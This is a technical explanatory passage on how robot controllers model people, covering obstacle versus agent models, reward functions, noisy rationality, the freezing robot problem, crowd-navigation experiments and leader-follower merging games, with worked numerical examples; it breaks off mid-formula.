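# Modelling people as approximately rational agents in robot control

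## Background: the robot, the person and the control loop

A robot that works near people has to choose its movements while they choose theirs, so its control software needs some assumption about what they will do. A crude one is that a person will keep walking at the same speed. Another is that the person has goals and will mostly choose actions that serve them. Roboticists call a person modelled this way an approximately rational agent, an idea they borrowed from economics and cognitive science.

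A self-driving car on a highway needs to move one lane to the left, where a human driver is slightly behind it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues programmed a simulated car that makes this move and relies on the driver to slow down.

Control engineers describe such a scene with four terms. The *state*, x, is the list of numbers that specifies the situation at one moment. In the driving simulator of Dorsa Sadigh's Berkeley dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), each car adds four numbers: two position coordinates, its heading and its speed. An *action*, u, is the input that a driver or a program applies at that moment, which in the simulator consists of a steering input and an acceleration input. The *dynamics*, f, are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and actions. For instance,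 speed in the simulator changes at the rate u₂ − μv, where u₂ is the acceleration input and μv is friction, which grows with the speed v. A *controller* is the program that picks the robot's actions.

The controller measures the state, computes an action, applies it and measures again, rather than choosing all its actions in advance. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, defines feedback as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. It calls the system a closed loop when the connections form a cycle. On the highway, the loop includes a person. When the car edges left, the driver behind sees it and eases off the accelerator, which widens the gap that the car measures next.

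Write R for the robot and H for the human. One step of the whole scene is then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

Sadigh assumes that the robot and the person act simultaneously, that the robot can measure the full physical state, and that the dynamics are deterministic, which is reasonable for a short encounter. The designer knows the dynamics f from physics and chooses the robot's input u_R. The person's input u_H is unknown, so the controller needs a model of it to predict future states.

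### Three ways to fill in the person's action

An example with invented numbers shows how much the robot's decision depends on its prediction of what the person will do. A robot car and a human-driven car are both travelling at 25 metres per second, with the human driver 12 metres behind. The robot car may merge ahead of her only if the gap will be at least 20 metres four seconds from now.

Engineers usually treat a gust of wind as a *disturbance*, an input that the controller must withstand. They assume nothing about it except its limits. They can treat a driver the same way, letting her action u_H(t) take any value in a bounded set and accepting a plan only if it works for every such value. If her acceleration can lie anywhere between −6 and +3 metres per second squared, after four seconds she could be 24 metres further forward than at constant speed, or 48 metres further back. In some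 of these cases she draws level with the robot car or passes it, so the plan to merge is not acceptable.

An *obstacle model* replaces the whole set with a single forecast path. The simplest forecast assumes constant speed, which keeps the driver 12 metres behind for all four seconds, so the merge ahead of her fails again and the car has to drop back. A much more sophisticated forecast still gives an obstacle model if it does not include u_R. *Navigating the Human Maze* (2024), a paper on robots moving through crowds, describes this as assuming that people carry on as if the robot were invisible. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) grant that this keeps a car physically safe, but object that it makes the car defensive and hard for others to read.

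With an *agent model*, u_H becomes a function of what the robot does. If the car stays in its lane, the driver has no reason to slow down. If it moves over, she would rather ease off than tailgate, and braking at just 1 metre per second squared widens the gap by 8 metres in four seconds, to the 20 metres that the merge requires. All three calculations use the same physics, but only this one allows the merge. A poster on the 2016 work by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues compares the two plans. The car merges behind the human driver when its controller treats her as a moving obstacle, and ahead of her when the controller anticipates her braking. The second plan is also riskier if the prediction is wrong, since a driver who is looking at her phone leaves the gap at 12 metres.

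A robot with an obstacle model still responds to what people have done. It measures the driver's position again at every step, and if she brakes, its next forecast starts from her lower speed. But its forecasts leave out how she will respond to what the robot is about to do, so the prediction is open-loop even though the interaction on the road is closed-loop.

A designer can model some people in the scene as agents and others as disturbances. Sadigh's equations allow a further input, w, for vehicles that are on the road but not interacting closely with the robot, such as a car two lanes over.

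Sadigh makes the plainest case for the agent model in section 1.1 of the dissertation. She writes that designers usually overlook the interaction by assuming that people act as "external disturbances just like moving obstacles", when they are "intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies". Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who worked with Sadigh on much of this research, likewise argues in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) that people react to what a robot does, so it cannot treat them as just moving obstacles. In *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, Clark (2017) quotes Dragan's complaint that self-driving cars class pedestrians and human-driven vehicles with rolling balls and windblown plastic bags.

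Sadigh's sentence conflates two rather different models of the driver. A disturbance model assumes almost nothing about her beyond her limits, whereas an obstacle model assumes that her predicted path is roughly right. The dissertation cites controllers of both kinds as evidence of common practice. Some treat other drivers as bounded disturbances, and others predict that they will hold their velocity or follow one of a few known trajectories. Sadigh co-wrote two of the cited papers, which supply the material for chapters 8 and 9, where the aim is a controller that provably meets a specification. The dissertation therefore uses the simpler models where guarantees are needed, but argues against them as descriptions of how a driver behaves.

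### Reward functions and planning ahead

An agent model needs some way to determine which action the person would pick. That is the job of a *reward function*, a rule that scores states and actions. For a driver, Sadigh builds it from five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. The reward for one time step is a weighted sum of them,

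r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ) = θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights, the *reward parameters*. Someone who hates to have another car close by has a large weight on closeness. Sadigh estimates the weights from recorded driving.

In a toy version with two features, progress has a weight of 1 and clearance has a weight of 2. The driver earns the progress point by continuing at speed and the clearance point whenever she has enough room in front of her.

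| | Driver brakes | Driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot car merges ahead of her | 2 | 1 |
| Robot car stays in its lane | 2 | 3 |

Her weights are the same in both rows, but her better action differs, so one fixed reward function yields a different u_H for each u_R.

Real driving decisions pay off over several steps: braking costs progress now and buys room a second later. The model therefore adds up rewards over a horizon of N steps to get a cumulative reward,

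R_H(x(0), u_R, u_H) = Σ r_H(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t); θ)

where u_R and u_H on the left stand for whole sequences of actions. The robot has a cumulative reward R_R of the same form. It too depends on both agents' actions, because whether a merge goes well depends on what the driver does.

Sadigh plans with these quantities using *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller searches for the sequence of N actions with the highest R_R, given the response that the model predicts for each sequence. It carries out only the first action, measures the new state, and then repeats the search. Computing a rule for every possible state in advance would be intractable for a system this complicated, and the car's sensors have limited range. Replanning also limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the driver doesn't brake as predicted, the car can detect this at the next measurement and still abandon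 the merge if it has enough room.

Here, "rational" means only that a person's actions fit some reward function, whatever that function contains. Sadigh models a distracted driver by taking the weights of an attentive one and lowering those on collision avoidance. The distracted driver still maximises her reward, but she is more likely to hit someone. An agent that maximises reward need not be selfish. *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017), a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes a project that adds a term for courtesy towards other drivers to a car's objective, and a human reward function can include such a term just as easily.

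One objection to such a loose definition is that it rules nothing out, because a flexible enough reward function could fit any behaviour after the fact. The model makes real predictions only once the designer has chosen a short list of features and required the same weights to explain behaviour in many situations.

### Noisy rationality

Nobody picks the best action every time. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

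P(u_H | x, u_R) = exp(β · Q_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q_H(x, u_R, u′; θ))

The sum runs over every action u′ open to the person. Q_H is the value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the most reward the person can collect afterwards. β is the *rationality coefficient*. Suppose the robot car has merged, and take the 2 for braking and the 1 for continuing as the values of Q_H. The driver then brakes with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. As β grows, the probability approaches 1. If the car stays in its lane, the probability of braking at β = 3 is 0.05.

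A low β makes a person's choices erratic, while unusual reward parameters θ change what she wants, and the two are easy to confuse. If the driver's weight on clearance falls from 2 to 0.5, braking is worth 0.5 to her and continuing is worth 1, so she brakes with probability 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.18 at β = 3. Lowering β could not produce these probabilities with the attentive driver's weights, because it only moves her towards even odds.

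β also means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities where they were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that train AI systems on people's judgements, notes that β cannot be identified from choices without a reference reward function to calibrate against. Sadigh's version of the formula has no β at all, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the size of the weights carry the noise.

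Because the formula is exponential, worse mistakes are rarer under the model, which matters for safety. When braking beats continuing by 10 points instead of 1, a driver with β = 1 fails to brake about once in 22,000 times. That may be realistic for a driver who is weighing her options, but a driver who has not looked up is no more likely to brake when the crash would be worse. The survey describes an alternative in which a person follows the formula 90 per cent of the time and chooses at random otherwise. With two options, every error then has a probability of at least 5 per cent, however serious it is.

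A single constant is also crude because people are more reliable at some tasks than at others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces β with a function of the state, and states that simple algorithms for collaboration often overestimate how rational people are. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) prefer to interpret β as a measure of how well the robot's model describes the person, rather than of how rational the person is. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, but she looks irrational to the robot because its model of her aims is wrong. Under this interpretation, a low β means that the controller should not trust its predictions much. The formula is still in use. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction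 via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, apply it to robots that move among several people at once, and mention both interpretations of β.

Modelling a person as noisily rational is not enough to make the model an agent model. Fisac and colleagues had a small quadcopter fly around a walking person, and gave each of her possible steps a value equal to minus the sum of its length and the distance that would remain to her goal. With the goal five metres ahead, a one-metre step towards it has a value of −5, a step to either side about −6.1 and a step back −7. At β = 1, if those four steps are her only options, their probabilities are 0.56, 0.18 for each side and 0.08. None of these numbers depends on the quadcopter's action, and Fisac and colleagues state that they assume the person does not react to the robot. The planner therefore still treats her as a moving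 obstacle, though it uses her goal to predict where she will go.

### Two roles for the person

The human driver in the merging example has her own destination, and the robot has to work around her. Dragan also considers people the robot is meant to help, and argues that a collaborative robot should optimise for what the person wants instead of a predefined reward function. A self-driving car deals with both kinds of people. As Dragan points out, it shares its passenger's objective, while the drivers around it have objectives that sometimes compete with its own.

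The mathematics of inference is much the same in the two cases, since both treat a person's actions as evidence about θ, but the car uses the resulting estimate differently. For the driver in the next lane, it uses the estimate of R_H to predict what the driver will do, and R_R remains whatever the car's designers chose. For the passenger, the estimate of R_H replaces R_R. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call the task of matching a system's objectives to those of its users the value-alignment problem. Work on human feedback also falls under value alignment, and it uses the same formula and the same β to describe the people who judge an AI system's outputs.

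The effect of an error in θ therefore depends on the person's role. If the car has the wrong θ for the driver behind it, it might predict that she will brake when she does not, and the next measurement will show the error. If it has the wrong θ for its passenger, it may carry out its plan perfectly and still give her a ride she did not want, and the motion of the cars will not show the error.

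## Deciding whether a person can be treated as an obstacle

An obstacle model is much easier to build than an agent model because it needs no data on how people respond to robots, so a designer should have a good reason to abandon it. The reason roboticists cite most often is the *freezing robot problem*, which Trautman and Krause described in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though people in the same crowd are getting through.

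### Two corridors

A robot can freeze for two different reasons, which two examples with invented numbers illustrate. In each example, a woman is walking down the middle of a corridor towards the robot. Her body has a radius of 0.3 metres, and the robot needs a clear strip 0.6 metres wide to pass her.

The first corridor is 3 metres wide, which leaves 1.2 metres free on either side of her. Suppose the controller treats her as a disturbance that may move sideways at up to 1 metre per second. After t seconds she could have moved up to t metres either way, so only 1.2 − t metres on each side are certain to be free. That is too narrow for the robot once t exceeds 0.6 seconds. The controller therefore rules out any passage more than 0.6 seconds ahead, and the robot stops because the forecast is too vague, even though the corridor has ample room for both of them. A forecast accurate to within e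 metres leaves 1.2 − e metres on each side, so the robot could still pass with an error of up to 0.6 metres.

The second corridor is only 1.6 metres wide. This time the robot has a perfect forecast of what she will do if it keeps out of her way, which is to walk straight on. That leaves 0.5 metres on each side, too little for the robot. If she steps aside by 0.2 metres, one side has 0.7 metres and the robot fits. An obstacle model cannot represent this step, because she takes it only if the robot comes towards her. Better forecasts would therefore not help here, although they fix the failure in the wide corridor.

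Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his Caltech thesis, extends the point to whole crowds. Let the cost c of a robot's path f_R be its length plus penalties for collisions, and suppose that the planner knows exactly which paths f₁ to f_n the n people will take. The best available path then costs

J*(n) = min over f_R of c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n)

The floor area is fixed and the people's paths do not depend on f_R, so J*(n) can only rise as each extra person takes up space. Uncertainty raises J*(n) further by spreading each person over more of the floor. The argument was aimed at planners that tried to prevent freezing with sharper forecasts. One earlier method stops the forecast's uncertainty from growing with time, on the grounds that the robot will soon measure again. That method would work in the wide corridor. The proof doesn't establish how many people it takes to block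 a real room, which has to be found by experiment.

### The cafeteria runs

Trautman's remedy is to couple the forecasts. He starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path and another over the robot's. He multiplies them together, and then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

ψ(d) = 1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how far the repulsion reaches, and α, which he chose between 0.9 and 0.99, sets its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. This makes near-collisions improbable, whichever agent gives way. The robot then carries out its own part of the most probable joint outcome, which in the narrow corridor would have the woman shift a little to one side. He rejected a simpler design,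 which would assume that people make way for whatever path the robot picks, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

This model has no reward function. If it works, that is evidence for predicting people's responses, but it leaves open whether those responses are best described as approximately rational choices.

To test the idea, he sent a robot six metres across a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, who were given no instructions apart from a warning sign at the door. In the table, *interacting* means that the planner used the coupling factor.

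| Controller | Forecast of people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Several possible goals per person, no response to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting, single-goal | Simpler individual forecasts, coupled | 89 | 28% |
| Interacting, multi-goal | Several possible goals per person, coupled | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive | Half a second ahead; the robot keeps to a straight line and varies its speed | 80 | not given |
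| Human with remote control | The driver's own judgement | 85 | 0% |

A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person or wall, neither side seemed to be resolving the problem, and Trautman pressed the emergency stop. He followed the robot on every run and made this judgement himself, although he had designed two of the planners. The noncooperative planner tended to avoid the middle of the room, where the diners were, and creep along the walls, where the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid them. Its poor record may therefore be partly due to the nearby walls.

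*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal article on the same 488 runs, reports that the reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre, where it hardly moved and in effect waited for the crowd to thin out. The multi-goal planner performed about as well as the human drivers at densities approaching 0.8. This comparison can only refer to travel time, since the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. Above 0.8, where diners stand almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners regularly failed.

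The article's main result is that the noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the multi-goal one. This overstates the difference, because the noncooperative planner did more of its runs in dense crowds. The thesis sorts the runs into bands by crowd density, and the four densest bands contain 58 of the noncooperative planner's 126 runs but only 21 of the multi-goal planner's 108. If the multi-goal planner had faced the same mix of densities as the noncooperative one, its rate in each band implies that about 32 per cent of its runs would have been unsafe, instead of 19. The single-goal planner's figure would rise from 28 to about 42 per cent. A fairer ratio between the noncooperative and multi-goal planners is therefore about two to one, though this is rough because the densest bands contain so few runs. The ranking of the three planners stays the same. The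 single-goal planner is still safer than the noncooperative one despite its cruder forecasts of individuals, which supports the thesis's conclusion that modelling cooperation mattered more than refining those forecasts.

### Cars at four-way stops

At a four-way stop, drivers from every direction must halt and then take turns. *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a 2015 New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes a Google test car that failed to get through one in 2009. The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. This resembles the narrow corridor more than the wide one, because even if the car had known exactly how the others would creep forward, it would have had no gap to wait for.

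Google's later software lets the car inch forward too, asserting its turn while it checks for signs that the other drivers are yielding. This hand-written rule for one kind of junction relies on some model of how drivers respond to the car, but evidently a much simpler one than a reward function.

Excessive caution may also cause accidents. Fortune (2015) reported that in 12 of the 16 minor accidents involving Google's cars, a human driver had hit the car from behind, and suggested that the cars' over-cautious driving might be to blame. This is weak evidence because the figure is not compared with how often ordinary cars are hit from behind, and in one of the 12 crashes a Google employee had braked manually.

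### Where an obstacle model is enough

With plenty of space, a robot doesn't need anyone to make way for it. When the diners stood around the edges of the hall and left the middle open, the noncooperative planner crossed efficiently. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) found the same thing when they looked for recordings of pedestrians on which to test planners. In much of the standard data, people walk almost straight, and the robot can often take a straight path too. In one recording, predicting that each person would continue their current motion for five seconds gave an average error of only 0.39 metres. In the 3-metre corridor, an error of that size would leave the robot 0.81 metres, more than it needs.

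A robot doesn't always need an agent model to behave politely either. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put people into the robot's map as predicted obstacles and generate several collision-free paths. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then picks the path that best fits social conventions, such as not walking between a photographer and the people posing. In four test settings, their legged robot spent less time in people's personal space than the rival systems did. They limited the work to low and moderate crowd densities, where there are usually several free paths.

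An obstacle model is also accurate for people who don't react to the robot. Someone facing the other way or reading her phone will walk the same path whatever the robot does. Whether people notice a robot also depends on the robot. Diners at Caltech overlooked the first version of Trautman's robot in crowds above about 0.3 people per square metre, so he made it bulkier with camera arms and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. *HiCrowd* (2026) tests its planner partly on pedestrians who never react, and notes that people behave this way around small robots they don't see in time.

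An agent model can be the more dangerous choice for people who do not react to the robot, because it may predict that they will step aside. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) compared planners in simulated crowds, and the two that anticipate pedestrians avoiding the robot reached the goal less often when the crowd ignored it. The paper's own controller estimates how reactive the people around it are. In unreactive crowds it succeeded in 95.5 per cent of runs, compared with 91.9 per cent for another policy that was trained on all five of the study's crowd types but made no such estimate. In reactive crowds the controller's paths averaged 11.0 metres and the other policy's averaged 13.9. A designer may therefore not have to make the same choice for everyone the robot meets.

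Some people get in the way on purpose. At the start of one cafeteria run, a diner noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to find a clear path, and kept moving round to stay in front of it. For someone like him, the worst-case calculation in the 3-metre corridor is no longer over-cautious, since he is able to close either side and wants to. The controller should then pick the plan with the best worst case,

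max over u_R of min over u_H of R_R(x(0), u_R, u_H)

where u_H ranges over everything that the person could physically do. The same treatment is right when the designer cannot rule out an adversary, such as a thief who wants to stop a delivery robot. It can also be right when an error could kill someone and the precaution costs little. On a drive with journalists, a Google car jerked to the right because an oncoming vehicle was approaching a red light too fast. The other driver stopped in good time, so the precaution cost the passengers only a jolt. If the controller applies the rule to every passer-by, however, the robot freezes in the wide corridor again.

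### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The thesis concluded that a model of cooperation is critical in dense crowds. The most direct recent challenge to this conclusion is *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026). The study had 80 participants, who worked in pairs in a space 3.5 metres square. Each pair built towers of blocks at small tables while a robot drove between the tables, so their paths crossed constantly. Half the participants were in Michigan with a slim robot weighing 24.5 kilograms, and half were in Toulouse with one weighing 227 kilograms.

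The robot used the same MPC planner throughout, with five different treatments of people:

- It did not perceive them at all.
- It predicted that they would stand still.
- It predicted that they would keep their current velocity.
- A neural network predicted everyone's paths together, with the robot included as one of the agents.
- A planner called CoHAN optimised the human and robot paths jointly, on the assumption that both sides cooperate.

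Stratton and colleagues measured the quality of the forecasts by average displacement error,

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t − s*_t‖

where s_t is the predicted position at step t, s*_t is the true one and T is the number of steps. Constant velocity had the lowest error at both sites, 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse. But lower error did not make the teams more productive, and in fact went with fewer goals reached per second. The two models that allow for cooperation did no better overall than the simple ones.

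This is partly because average displacement error (ADE) doesn't distinguish the errors that matter to the robot from those that don't. Suppose a woman is about to cross in front of the robot. One forecast puts her half a metre ahead of her true position at every step, and another half a metre behind. Both have an ADE of 0.5 metres, but only the second suggests that the robot has time to pass in front of her.

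The robot that did not perceive people scored higher on team productivity than the robots that used either cooperative model. This hardly supports the obstacle model, because that robot drove toward its goals at no more than 0.3 metres per second and left people to avoid it. People also reported more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the neural network.

People do not always make way for a robot, which is a problem for planners that rely on them to do so. Stratton and colleagues computed a score that is positive when an agent moves to avoid a coming collision and negative when it moves more directly towards one. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.032 towards people, and people averaged −0.041 towards the robot. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.183 and people averaged 0.024. People in Michigan often ignored the small robot and reached around it, and it got stuck near its goals.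 The researchers suspect that robot size explains the difference between the sites, but the sites also differed in the participants' ages and perhaps in culture.

CoHAN assumes that the robot and the person cooperate equally, which was false at both sites. An agent model does not have to assume this, and one with reward parameters learned from watching these participants might well have predicted that they would not give way. The study did not test such a model, so its results are evidence against assuming cooperation but provide little evidence about learned reward functions.

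Other experiments with real robots support modelling interaction. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes a planner that computes the robot's path and people's reactions to it together. In earlier laboratory runs, it was safer and more efficient than an MPC planner with constant-velocity forecasts. Those runs used positions from a motion-capture system, whereas a robot in the field has to work with noisy estimates.

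Very simple planners can also do well. In *Following Is All You Need*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot follow a pedestrian going its way, using a basic planner that steers by attraction to the goal and repulsion from people. In the busiest stretch of a recorded promenade, the robot averaged 0.25 video frames in collision per run, compared with 2.7 for the basic planner alone, 123 for a planner with constant-velocity forecasts and 138 for one with learned forecasts. The basic planner's success depends on the scene, however. At a busy crossing it averaged 125 frames, against 19 for constant-velocity forecasts. When few people are around, the robot follows nobody and the basic planner is sufficient.

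These pedestrians were replayed from video and could not react to the robot, so anticipating reactions could not improve a planner's performance. Many tests share this limitation. In the crowd simulator used by *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 simulated people avoid one another but do not respond to the robot. A high score there shows that a planner can cope with people who ignore it, but not whether it would have done better by counting on their response.

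Tests with replayed crowds can still reveal a poor forecast. Trautman and Patel removed one pedestrian at a time from a recording and gave the planner that person's start and destination, so at least one path through the crowd had to exist. In 48 per cent of the shorter runs, a standard reactive planner still took a route more than 1.25 times as long as the removed pedestrian's. These detours are like the wide corridor case, because better forecasts would have revealed the free path.

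A robot that never freezes isn't necessarily better, either. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, blame freezing on planners that treat people as moving obstacles. The policy they trained in simulation ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent of episodes, but it hit a pedestrian in 4.5 per cent of episodes with five people in the room and in 17.4 per cent with ten. Its training penalised running out of time as heavily as a collision, which encourages the robot to keep going when it should wait.

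### Signs that a deployed robot needs an agent model

The robot's logs can help show whether treating people as obstacles is causing problems. Possible signs include long waits while people stream past, repeated replanning without progress, routes much longer than those people take between the same two points, and staying close to the walls. Another is that people go first at every doorway and junction, even when the robot arrived well before them. Freezing can also prolong itself. People at Caltech found a completely stopped robot hard to interpret, since it might have been waiting for them or switched off.

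Poor sensors and vague forecasts produce the same symptoms as treating people as obstacles, so an engineer should rule them out first. She can take a case from the log where the robot waited, give the planner the paths that people actually took, and run it again. If the planner now finds a way through, there was enough room without anyone giving way, and the robot needs better forecasts. If it still finds none, although people regularly get through that spot when it is just as crowded, the planner probably lacks a model of how others make room.

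To find out whether people make room for this particular robot, the engineer can have it edge forward, with someone ready to stop it, and compare how people move then with how they move when it stands still. If they shift to let it in, an agent model has a response to predict. If they carry on as before, as many of the participants in Michigan did, an accurate agent model would keep the robot waiting, just as treating people as obstacles would. In that case, a more conspicuous body or a quieter route would help more than a new model.

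## Choosing how the modelled person responds to the robot

An engineer who finds that people make room for her robot still has to decide what the modelled person is responding to. A driver might react only to the robot car's current movement, or she might also guess where it is heading or work out what it would do if she sped up. With the same reward function, the model can predict opposite actions depending on which of these it assumes.

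### The full game and the objections to solving it

In its most general form, the encounter is a game between two players who each try to maximise their own reward. Dragan gives both players reward parameters, θ_R for the robot and θ_H for the person, and neither knows the other's. Sadigh adds these parameters to the state, s = (x, θ_R, θ_H), of which each player sees x and their own θ. A solution is a pair of policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what a player has seen so far. The pair must be a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player could gain if only they changed their policy.

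Dragan and Sadigh set this game aside for the same three reasons, one of which is the amount of computation it requires. When the driver eases off, she also gives the robot evidence about θ_H, so her best action depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's best action likewise depends on what she will conclude. Sadigh says the computation is prohibitive even with finitely many states and actions, and in 2017 she knew of no method for continuous ones such as positions and speeds.

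The game can also have several equilibria. In this merging game with invented payoffs, the robot's payoff comes first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot car merges | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Robot car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the car merges and she yields, neither gains by switching, because the car would drop from 3 to 0 and she would drop from 1 to −10. The same is true if the car waits and she continues, so both outcomes are equilibria. The payoffs don't determine which one the driver has in mind. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. The car merges with probability 3/14, she yields with probability 11/14, and they crash about once in 22 encounters. Each then averages 0.21 points, less than the 1 point a player gets for letting the other go first.

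The remaining objection is that, as Sadigh writes, people do not solve games in everyday tasks. Even a computer that found every equilibrium might therefore predict drivers badly.

### A person who shares the robot's goal

The simplest substitute is a perfect collaborator. The designer assumes that the person has the robot's own reward, r_H = r_R, and that both of them know it. Planning then becomes an ordinary optimisation over both sets of actions,

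(u_R*, u_H*) = argmax over u_R, u_H of R_R(x(0), u_R, u_H)

as if the robot could steer the person too. In the merging game, the robot looks for its own highest payoff, finds the 3, and expects the driver to yield. Her payoffs do not enter the calculation.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tried this model on a shared route-planning task. Each participant controlled a cartoon figure on a screen, and a simulated robot moved around the same area. Between them, they had to visit five or six locations as quickly as possible, without being able to communicate. Some locations needed both of them to be present, and either could handle the rest alone.

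Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot computed the best joint plan at the start and kept to its own part unless the plan became unworkable. The reactive robot computed a new joint plan whenever the participant reached a location. The predictive robot replanned while the participant was on the way to a location. For half the participants, it received the chosen destination directly (the "oracle" version). For the other half, it had to infer the destination from the participant's movement, and it was wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

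Liu and colleagues recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding those who failed attention checks or were affected by an experimental error. The reactive robot's teams finished a layout 0.52 seconds sooner on average than the fixed robot's. The predictive robot saved a further 0.47 seconds when it inferred the participant's destination and 0.69 seconds when it was told. Participants preferred the predictive robot, and rated even the error-prone version 0.91 points higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale. Replanning also reduced duplicated effort, as the robot and the participant competed for the same location 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot and 8.6 per cent with the robot that inferred destinations.

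The study is good evidence for replanning early, but it doesn't show that people are perfect collaborators, because all the robots assumed they were and differed only in when they corrected their plans. The size of the time savings may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers picked layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to differ. A wrong prediction also caused only a short detour, since the figures could not injure each other, and replanning a tenth of a second later is much less useful if the error has already caused a crash.

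### A person who does not look ahead

A collaborator may want the right outcome but choose whatever is best at the moment. Dragan models this short-sighted person by replacing the cumulative reward with the reward for a single step:

u_H*(t) = argmax over u_H of r_R(x(t), u_R(t), u_H)

The robot still maximises R_R over the whole horizon, but now takes this response into account. It can therefore choose an action that makes the person's short-sighted choice good in the long run too.

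Suppose a robot hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. The invented costs below measure how awkwardly she has to hold her arm, first when she takes the mug and then when she puts it down.

| Robot's offer | Person's grasp | Cost when taking | Cost at shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards her | Handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Handle towards her | Rim | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Handle away from her | Rim | 3 | 1 | 4 |
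| Handle away from her | Body of the mug | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A robot that assumes a perfect collaborator turns the handle towards her, expecting her to take the rim for a total cost of 3. If she is short-sighted, she takes the handle instead and her total is 7. A robot that models her as short-sighted turns the handle away, and she takes the rim for a total of 4. Wrongly assuming that she is short-sighted therefore adds 1 to her total, while wrongly assuming that she plans ahead adds 3.

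Dragan summarises an experiment in which participants took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal. The robot chose how to hold the object by assuming that participants would minimise discomfort only at the handover. It guided them to grasps that were also better at the goal.

The robot, however, relied on a formula for discomfort that the researchers had written themselves. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues later asked whether that formula was accurate even for an average person, and tried to learn a separate one for each person from the grasps she chose. An inaccurate formula also causes problems when the robot models people as short-sighted. Someone with a stiff wrist might take the handle because that is easier for her overall, and a robot with the wrong formula would wrongly conclude that she had failed to look ahead.

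### A person who responds to the robot's plan

Drivers in neighbouring lanes have their own destinations, so neither collaborator model suits them. Sadigh's alternative gives the driver her own reward function and assumes that she takes the robot's plan as fixed. Her *best response* is

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x(0), u_R, u_H)

and the robot chooses the plan that does best once she has responded:

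u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x(0), u_R, u_H*(u_R))

This is a leader-follower model, with the robot as leader. It removes the problem of multiple equilibria in the merging game. If the car commits to merging, the driver's best response is to yield, and the car gets 3. If the car commits to waiting, she continues and the car gets 1, so the car chooses to merge.

In older planners, which use an obstacle model, the robot takes the driver's path as fixed and adapts completely to it. If it predicts that she will continue, it waits. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) criticises the newer best-response model for making the person adapt completely to the robot instead. In both models, one side never tries to influence the other.

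The driver may also think that she is the leader. She then expects the car to wait if she continues, and the car predicts that she will yield if it merges, so both go and get −10. If each instead assumes that the other is leading, the car waits, she yields, and they get nothing.

Modelling her as noisily rational does not prevent this mistake. Once the car has merged, yielding is worth 11 points more to her than continuing, so at β = 1 the model predicts that she will fail to yield about once in 60,000 times. But this assumes she sees the merge as settled. If she thinks the car has not yet committed to merging, she may have good reason to continue, even though the robot's model gave that almost no probability.

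A safer calculation includes the probability q that she will yield, allowing for both kinds of driver. Merging is better than waiting only if

3q − 10(1 − q) > 1 − q

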